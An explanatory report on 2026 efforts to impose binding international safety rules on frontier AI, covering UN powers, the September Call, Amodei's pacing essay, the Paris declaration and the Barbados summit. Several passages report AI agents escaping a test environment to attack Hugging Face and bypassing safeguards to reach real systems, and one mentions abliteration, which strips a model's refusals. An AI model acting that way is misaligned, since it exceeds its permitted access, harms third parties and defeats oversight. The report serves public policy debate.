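# Calls for Binding AI Safety Measures Through the United Nations, and Why States Resist Limits on AI Development

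## What the United Nations can require of states, and how frontier AI came before it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A small number of companies develop it, most of them in the United States and China. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of these models and asked UN member states to explore an international institution to oversee them. Norway and Finland launched the appeal, titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the September Call). The next day, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international control. China supports talks on AI at the UN but had already dismissed calls for a slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in how fast frontier AI becomes more capable.

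The signatories want binding measures, meaning rules that states or companies must legally follow, not pledges or recommendations. The UN has no legislature that could enact such rules for the whole world. It can act through General Assembly resolutions, Security Council decisions, or treaties, which differ considerably in what they require.

### How a UN rule comes to bind

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, lets the Assembly discuss almost any international question, but on matters of policy it can only make recommendations. Even if 190 states voted for a resolution on AI testing, every government would still be legally free to ignore it. Much of what is called global AI governance is also non-binding. For example, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, issued a Recommendation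 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first widely adopted global standard on the subject, but a government that does not apply the Recommendation's principles breaks no international law.

The Assembly has authority over the UN's own affairs. It sets the budget and each member's share of the cost, creates subsidiary bodies, and can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty. A majority could therefore create and fund an AI institution over American or Chinese objections, but it could not compel either country to let the institution's staff into a data centre.

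The UN Security Council, which has 15 members, can compel states to act. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions, whether or not they had a vote. To impose measures on unwilling states, the Council normally acts under Chapter VII, which requires it to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order sanctions or authorise force. Most such decisions concern one country or one war, but the Council has occasionally set general rules. In 2004, Resolution 1540 ordered every state to adopt laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It is probably the closest precedent for a Council rule on frontier AI.

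A decision of this kind needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, though not by abstaining. The Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain on certain resolutions about settling it peacefully. That rule does not cover Chapter VII decisions, so the United States and China could still vote on limits to their own AI industries. Since 2022 the Assembly has held a debate after each veto, which may embarrass the state that cast it but does not revive the resolution. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and either could block a binding Council decision on frontier models.

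Any group of states can negotiate a treaty, inside the UN or outside it, without facing a veto. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratification, the formal step that follows signature. To ratify what the US Constitution calls a treaty, a president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Many treaties also let a party leave after giving notice. The General Assembly convened the talks that led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. A frontier AI treaty could likewise take effect only among countries that have no frontier developers.

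The comparison is inexact because AI companies sell abroad. Parties to a treaty could make testing a condition of access to their markets, and an American developer selling there would have to comply even if the United States had never signed. The European Union's AI Act already applies to providers from outside the EU that place models on its market. How effective such a condition would be depends on the size of the markets and on whether the danger comes from models on sale or from models still inside a laboratory, which no import rule would cover.

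In all of these cases the duty falls first on states. Neither the Council nor a treaty would ordinarily order OpenAI or DeepSeek to submit a model for testing; their governments would have to pass a law or use powers they already hold. Governments can also do this without an international rule. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. An international obligation would give each side a reason to expect that the other's companies face the same restraint, which national power cannot do.

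### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN already has two bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and a forum, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory group to Secretary-General António Guterres, built support for the idea of a scientific panel. Member states then committed to both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

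The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent governments. The Secretary-General proposes members and the Assembly appoints them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, is a co-chair. The Scientific Panel's task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and produce one summary report a year, which the resolution describes as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its mandate excludes military AI.

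The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. The Panel presents its report there. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the resolution schedules the next for New York in 2027. The co-chairs end the meeting with a summary, so governments do not have to agree on a text and take on no new duties.

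The output so far is modest. The Panel released a Preliminary Report at Geneva in July. According to Hickok and colleagues, it stressed an urgent need for guardrails and presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Guterres also announced a pledge on child safety, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency. In September the Panel published a brief on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. That brief is much closer to the concerns of the September Call than the July report is, at least as Hickok and colleagues summarise it.

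Those five writers belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that proposed such a panel to the UN in 2023. They call the UN a leading force in AI governance, which is generous, since most of what they list consists of reports, recommendations and forums, and the binding instrument they mention, on autonomous weapons, is still under discussion. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue but has no power to impose such measures on its members, so neither body can impose them either. States also chose the word "non-prescriptive" deliberately, since a sceptical government can more easily accept a panel that may not recommend policy. The panel can still affect what governments do by narrowing what they can plausibly dispute.

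### The essay of 12 September

Some of the pressure for stronger measures came from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

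A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay in his own name, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

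He also explained why he had not supported the pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thought that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies use it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Under pacing as he means it, training continues, but companies take the time to make a model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

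Amodei asked each company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, examine the training process as well as the finished model, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require the others to do the same. He compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

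He called for frontier companies in democracies to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. He was presumably referring to competition law, since an agreement between rivals to hold back a product looks a lot like a cartel.

The essay's proposal for China was more guarded. It called for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and to take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. In passages that Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" US companies hold over authoritarian regimes, especially China's. If they slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese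 projects would pull ahead and could put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. To preserve the lead, he recommended withholding AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, tightening security at AI companies, and cracking down on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

The essay asked for much less than some of the coverage implied. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported it as a call for a global slowdown. In the essay, the global slowdown comes last, depends on what China will accept, and appears alongside export controls meant to keep China behind. Amodei's outline of the three steps gives the UN no role. Shultz objects that the essay inflames relations with the country whose cooperation matters most, and that it implies without evidence that people in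 China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. The first objection fairly describes a tension in the plan, whatever one makes of its premises.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises the lack of enforcement. He points out that bank supervisors are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties, while outside monitors invited by a company have no comparable backing. He adds that Amodei, despite his worry, had not delayed Anthropic's stock market listing. The point about penalties seems right for the voluntary commitment, though Amodei's original essay did ask governments to make evaluators compulsory for other companies. By November, Amodei had shifted his emphasis further towards law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators, mandatory risk assessment and testing,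 and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The industry's response

Isaac reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all posted on social media the same day, agreeing that a slower pace was needed. Musk's post read "Dario is right". According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development, and the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Such agreement was unusual among competitors who do not much like one another, but it was easy to express because the posts did not commit any company to a specific delay.

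Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, disagreed. Parekh dates Huang's dissent to two days before the essay, so it began as a reply to the general alarm, and he stated it more strongly afterwards. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he said that predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years are irresponsible and have no basis in science. He put the chance of such an outcome by 2030 at zero. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he suspects the people who issue the warnings have ulterior motives.

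Dina (2026) noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that only weeks earlier Huang had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements can be reconciled, since one company choosing to slow down is different from a whole industry slowing down together. But saying 0% is a much stronger claim than doubting the evidence, and harder to defend. Nvidia earns its money from the build-out that a slowdown might curb, while Anthropic, as a leading company, might gain from rules that lock in companies' current positions. Each side can therefore suspect the other's motives, but those motives are little evidence of who is right.

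### The week at the UN

The General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders opened ten days after the essay. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

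The September Call came out on Monday the 21st, the day before the speeches began. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (AFP, The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported its signatories' warning that AI could develop faster than the ability to control it. Neither the United States nor China signed. On Tuesday Trump told the Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted that phrase with the plans of the two leading AI executives in the United States, Altman and Amodei, who were due to brief the Security Council the following afternoon. The schedule also listed Bengio and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were invited to make statements.

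France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and used it to convene the meeting of Wednesday 23 September, which its foreign minister chaired. The Council had discussed AI in earlier years, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This argument matters legally because the Council is responsible for international peace and security, and it could not impose anything on AI developers' home states under Chapter VII without first finding that the technology threatens the peace or has already contributed to a breach of it.

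The meeting was a briefing, in which members hear speakers and state positions, and no binding resolution was under consideration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China's ambassador took the opposite position. Because the United States can veto resolutions, Kratsios's statement meant that a binding one had no prospect of passing for the time being.

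The two governments did reach one agreement outside the UN. Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week led to a narrow deal on AI incidents, including steps towards a hotline through which each country could report them to the other.

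## The states calling for control of frontier AI

None of the 20 countries whose leaders launched the September Call has a company competing with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to build the most capable model. Their citizens use frontier AI and a serious accident could easily affect them, but their governments have no authority over American or Chinese laboratories. The text they agreed on is therefore short and polite, and most of it is about what others should do.

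### The three demands

The official version, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has fewer than 300 words before the signatures. The leaders begin with what AI could do for science, economies and people's lives. They then mention recent cases in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and accessed real-world systems without permission. They name no company, but the description fits the July attack on Hugging Face. They conclude that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

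The leaders say companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Before releasing a model, a developer would have to test whether it can, for example, break into a secure network or help someone make a pathogen, and outside evaluators would also assess the risks. The leaders add that these evaluators need to be qualified and have sufficient access. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product learns much less than one who can see how the company trained it.

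"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the Call, but its placement is odd. A company can make a test compulsory under its own procedures, but it can also change those procedures. Making testing mandatory in the ordinary sense requires a law, which the leaders do not promise, though they probably have legislation in mind. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, so the Commission and the eight EU governments on the list were partly asking the rest of the world to adopt similar requirements. Independent evaluation would go further than the Act, which allows providers to evaluate their own models.

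Testing before release also does not prevent accidents during the tests. The July attack began in a test environment, during the kind of exercise that the leaders want to make compulsory. Preventing a repeat would require rules on how companies handle models inside their own laboratories. The general phrase about safety protocols could cover such rules, but the Call contains nothing more specific.

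The leaders want governments and regional organisations to adopt common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. With common standards, a government that cannot test a model could rely on a test done elsewhere, and a developer would not face different tests in each country. Incident reporting is probably the easiest demand to meet. Aviation authorities have exchanged accident findings for decades, and even a government that dislikes international oversight would want to hear about a failure abroad before a similar one happens at home. But the leaders do not define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

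In the request that attracted most of the headlines, the leaders asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". A government could explore the idea, decide against it and still have done everything the leaders asked. If states did create the institution, it would set standards, enable verification (the means for parties to an agreement to check that the others comply) and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes markedly more dangerous, for example when it can carry out AI research without human help. Several developers already set such thresholds in their own safety policies. The Call names no thresholds and does not specify who would measure them or what states would do once convened.

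Small differences in wording change what the leaders appear to be asking for. A fact box in the Norwegian broadcaster NRK's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) said the institution could summon states that cross the limits, much as a court might. In the official text, it is the technology that crosses the threshold, and the states then meet to discuss it. The headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) said the leaders were seeking a UN-backed body, omitting the word "explore". *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) compared the push to the nuclear arms treaties of the early atomic age, but the Call does not contain the words "treaty" or "binding". The leaders do want one binding measure, mandatory testing, but they have asked only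 for a discussion of the institution.

Some signatories used firmer language than the document they signed. In a Finnish-language statement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Alexander Stubb encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have bodies with these powers, and he did not mention exploring. The document's softer wording may have been needed to get 20 countries to sign.

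The Call does not include a slowdown either, or a halt to development above some level of capability. Stubb said that people could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. In NRK's version of the remark, the third option is to slow development, which he also does not choose. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came closer to calling for a slowdown when he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, but he gave no figure or test for that pace. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter that sought a pause, responded in a statement by Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. It welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that leaders made that week and added that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

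### Who signed at launch, and who did not

Eleven of the 20 countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova. The others are Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Most signatories are presidents or prime ministers, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. The list included nobody from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia, and it lacked 19 of the EU's 27 governments, including Italy, Poland and Sweden.

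The coalition formed quickly and informally. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he had texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Emmanuel Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. Leaders and their aides told the reporters that they saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology that was driving its stock market and economic growth.

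The statement stayed open for others to join. A day after the launch, 21 countries had signed, and by 20 November 32 countries and the Commission had, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The 32 countries make up about a sixth of the UN's membership, a respectable but not overwhelming share for a text that is so easy to sign.

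The countries missing at launch matter more than the number that signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* added South Korea. Brazil was not on the launch list either. The United States objects to any global governance of AI, while China objects to a slowdown and to technological blocs. The positions of the other six are less clear, and Le Monde Informatique sensibly warned that declining to sign is different from opposing the idea.

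France is the clearest case of that difference. Its minister for AI had not explained the missing signature when Le Monde Informatique went to press, yet on the same day its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Security Council's meeting on AI. He compared the moment with the beginning of the atomic age and said that the international community "must now regulate AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). France may not have wanted to join Norway and Finland's initiative while it had its own under way. Seven weeks later, all three countries signed a declaration in Paris.

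Japan also signed in Paris, and it has a record of supporting voluntary common rules. As G7 chair in 2023, it started the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. South Korea has a similar record. It hosted the 2024 summit at which companies made the voluntary Frontier Safety Commitments, and its own AI law took effect in January 2026, but the country was not among the first signatories in Paris.

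India and Brazil were missing from both lists, but neither government rejects a UN role on principle. In July 2025, both had endorsed a statement on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies, which Brazil chaired that year. The statement placed the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed developing countries' access to the technology. BRICS members South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed the September Call, so membership did not prevent a country from joining. India's and Brazil's interest in access suggests they would ask for it in return for joining.

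### Britain's plan for the G20

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, in 2027. According to Stanciuc, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the September Call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement there. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions and would look for a single set of global standards to ensure that development is safe.

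The G20 has a large advantage over a coalition of the willing because it includes states that would not join one. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil are all members, as are France, Germany and the European Union. Britain also has more technical standing than most hosts because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States would raise its objections there too. Norway and Finland, which began the September Call, are not members, and neither are most of the small states that want a say.

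Governments might still be able to share a single set of AI standards if each were free to adopt it through its own laws, as many have done in finance. After the 2008 crash, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which has no treaty behind it and cannot compel its members, but many national regulators have written its standards into their rules. Carney, who chaired the board from 2011 to 2018, has now proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints for AI, and the resemblance is probably deliberate. This approach is harder to apply to AI because banking regulators already had legal power over their banks and mostly agreed that a crisis had occurred, while the American government does not accept that frontier AI development needs this kind of restraint.

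### The signatories' case

Supporters argue that the risks of frontier AI cross borders and that companies cannot police themselves. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, made a version of this argument when NRK asked him what such a call changes. He called the question fair and answered that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research while the consequences are global.

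In Paris in November, governments and companies jointly declared that "frontier models transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". Gill said before the Barbados summit that models may come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". This seems plainly true, since people in most countries can use a new American model within days of its release, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory can attack a server on another continent. A government can keep an unsafe product off its own market but has no such power over a model still inside a foreign laboratory, so the argument for international action is strongest for such models. The United States and China conceded something similar when they agreed to work towards a hotline for AI incidents.

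The claim about companies comes largely from the companies themselves. Sam Altman said at the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Miliband said the executives were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and added that "we cannot ignore them because they are right."

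The argument does not depend on the executives' sincerity, though their statements will not persuade anyone who thinks they exaggerate, as Jensen Huang does, or that they stand to gain from regulation. A company that holds a model back for another three months of testing pays for the delay and may lose customers to a rival that did not wait, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Even a well-meaning company will therefore tend to test less than everyone else would like, whether the dangers are modest or catastrophic. This is the usual reason for regulating chemical plants and aircraft.

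The argument establishes a need for regulation, but not necessarily by the UN. If the US government thoroughly regulated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google itself, the signatories would have much less to complain about, but they doubt it will. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he hears the American president saying that "the only thing that matters is beating China in the competition". This is Støre's account of Trump's view, but it shows why Norway sought an international solution. Norway's case is strongest if the US does not act, but US consent will then also be hardest to get.

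### The Paris declaration

Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined. Companies signed the resulting declaration alongside heads of government, which had not been possible with the September Call.

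The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories. It names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, without Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

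The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Google's absence is a major gap because the declaration is about frontier models and Google is one of the three leading companies in the field. No Chinese developer was on either of the early lists.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and policy makers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The signatories also want faster alerts about serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels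 for whistleblowers.

The commitment on independent evaluation is weaker than it was in September. Developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. Companies that already admit outside evaluators can carry on as before, and others can refuse by saying that evaluation was not appropriate. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised. Companies must already comply with any such standards that are law, and where a country has none, the commitment requires nothing. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important national authority is the American government, which did not sign.

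The Paris text is stronger than the Call in one respect, because developers promise to create ways to shut down any model within their control, "including during training and internal use". This commitment covers models still inside the laboratory, where the July incident began, whereas a rule about testing before release does not. The declaration also deals with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and alter them. The signatories acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's trained refusals. They say they want to address it without losing the benefits of open release, but they leave the question of how to do both for later.

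The French safety group CeSIA said, with good reason, that the declaration lacks teeth. It has no deadlines, penalties or capability thresholds and, as Stanciuc pointed out, no shared limits on risk, so the companies have not agreed on any result that would oblige all of them to hold a model back. The international institution is gone too, and the closest thing to it is an undertaking to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information on incidents. The signatories' list of urgent priorities includes "verification" in the Dutch copy but not in the Canadian one.

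The declaration would have some force if governments adopted an idea that Macron raised two weeks later. In a video message to the Barbados summit, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the declaration's principles. The EU could in theory enact such a condition. But principles qualified by "where appropriate" are too vague to make a good legal test, so lawmakers would first have to write the specific duties that the signatories avoided.

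### Barbados, and the states without frontier developers

The UN and the government of Barbados co-hosted the summit in the capital, Bridgetown, on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda. António Guterres asked there for a multilateral risk management framework within a year.

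The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it, participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that they had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the September Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Leaders in Bridgetown talked at least as much about who gets access to the models as about controlling them, which had been the main topic in September.

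The computing power needed to train and run AI models is the most expensive item on the list. Few developing countries can buy enough advanced chips to train a large model, or even to run one for their own public services. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most of this computing, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. Such a pool could let a health ministry adapt an existing model to local needs, or let researchers check how well a model works before their government buys it, but it would not produce a rival to OpenAI.

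Gill said that many countries can neither test a model developed elsewhere nor prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, he said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A common reporting system would be of limited use to a government without the experts to read the reports. In a brief released the day before the summit, the Scientific Panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A model that passes its safety tests in English may therefore fail in Barbados, where local people are best placed to detect the failure.

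These governments also want a vote on AI rules, or at least a place in the discussions. Mottley said that small states often have no chance to share their views on rules that affect them. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Equal voting in the General Assembly is one reason small states like to keep the subject at the UN and large ones often prefer to settle it elsewhere.

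Mottley also made more pointed demands in a public conversation with Guterres. She agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She called the kill switch a condition of sale. It is quite a modest right for a buyer, and a government could write it into a contract. It would help if a model that Barbados had bought began to malfunction, but it would not stop an agent attacking the bank from servers abroad. For that, Barbados would need the cooperation of the company or of the country hosting the servers. On payment, the Paris signatories recognised only that the law should clarify responsibility.

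These demands come with a worry that controls on frontier AI could preserve the present order. If states agreed that nobody may build a model more capable than today's best, the companies that already have such models would keep them, along with their customers and income, while a country that hoped to build its own in ten years might have signed away its chance to overtake them. Testing rules can have a milder version of the same effect, because an evaluation takes up a much larger share of a Nairobi start-up's budget than of Microsoft's. Limits on open-weight release would probably hurt most, since countries that cannot train a large model depend on ones they can download and adapt.

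The comparison with nuclear weapons, which European leaders favour, does not help the case for controlling AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states that had already tested nuclear weapons as nuclear-weapon states, and every other party promises never to acquire them. India has never joined and calls the arrangement discriminatory. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, addressed the same grievance at the Security Council when he warned of major powers seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models.

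One reply to this worry, which the signatories have not emphasized, is that if AI is already speeding up its own development, the leading companies will pull further ahead every year without a treaty. Limiting their pace would give everyone else time to catch up, provided that the limit applied only to the most capable models and left smaller developers alone. Whether limits entrench the leaders or hold them back depends on where the threshold is set and who sets it. Developing countries also do not all share the same view. Kenya and South Africa signed the September Call at launch, and Sierra Leone was an early signatory in Paris. Liberia's ambassador warned at the UN in September that "today's hesitation" could become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

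The September Call seems to anticipate the objection. It says that stronger oversight must not make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries, and asks that every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. It does not offer computing power, models or money. The institution it describes would convene states when AI crosses a threshold, which does not in itself forbid a latecomer to cross it too. The signatories in Paris promised to make evaluation methods more accessible across regions and supported open-weight development. The participants in Bridgetown went furthest on resources, and Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, but the summit produced an appeal to investors that obliges nobody to contribute.

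The September leaders did not say how the new institution would allocate votes. It could give Barbados the same vote as the United States, as the General Assembly does, or give special weight to the countries where the developers are, as the Security Council in effect does. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept equal votes on limits to their own industries, and states such as Barbados would have little reason to welcome a body in which they had no vote.

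## Designs for international rules, from a framework convention to a halt

The September signatories barely specified the powers of their proposed institution. Diplomats, AI executives, scientists and campaigners have offered more specific designs, ranging from a set of shared principles to a treaty banning anyone from training a model like today's best. The order from mild to severe is approximate, because a convention that starts with principles can add strict rules later.

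To compare these designs, suppose an American company is about to train a model called Heron. Training will take 100 days and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), a plausible figure for a large frontier model. The company plans to use Heron for its own research for two months and then sell access to it worldwide. It expects Heron to be able to do a week's worth of AI research unaided, break into poorly defended networks, and provide extensive information about dangerous pathogens. Like other leading developers, the company already tests for such abilities and lets some outsiders check the results.

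### Guterres's framework

António Guterres made the most recent and mildest proposal. At the end of the Barbados summit, he asked member states to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica reported that he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, along with support for countries that could not otherwise implement these. He also wanted more openness about near misses so that countries could learn from one another.

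From Bridgetown, he called on states to "begin discussions", which a government could do by sending a diplomat to a meeting. He also asked for a finished framework by late 2027, which is much more ambitious.

The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and that companies must be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers had to answer for their products. Regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft, withdraw a drug or shut down a reactor, but the framework as Guterres described it gives nobody comparable power over a model. It also leaves open who would provide oversight and whether it would be a treaty.

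Heron's developer would report its test results in a common format, admit an independent evaluator and disclose incidents. It already does much of this, so the added burden would probably be some extra staff and perhaps a few weeks' delay. Only American law could require the company to do any of it.

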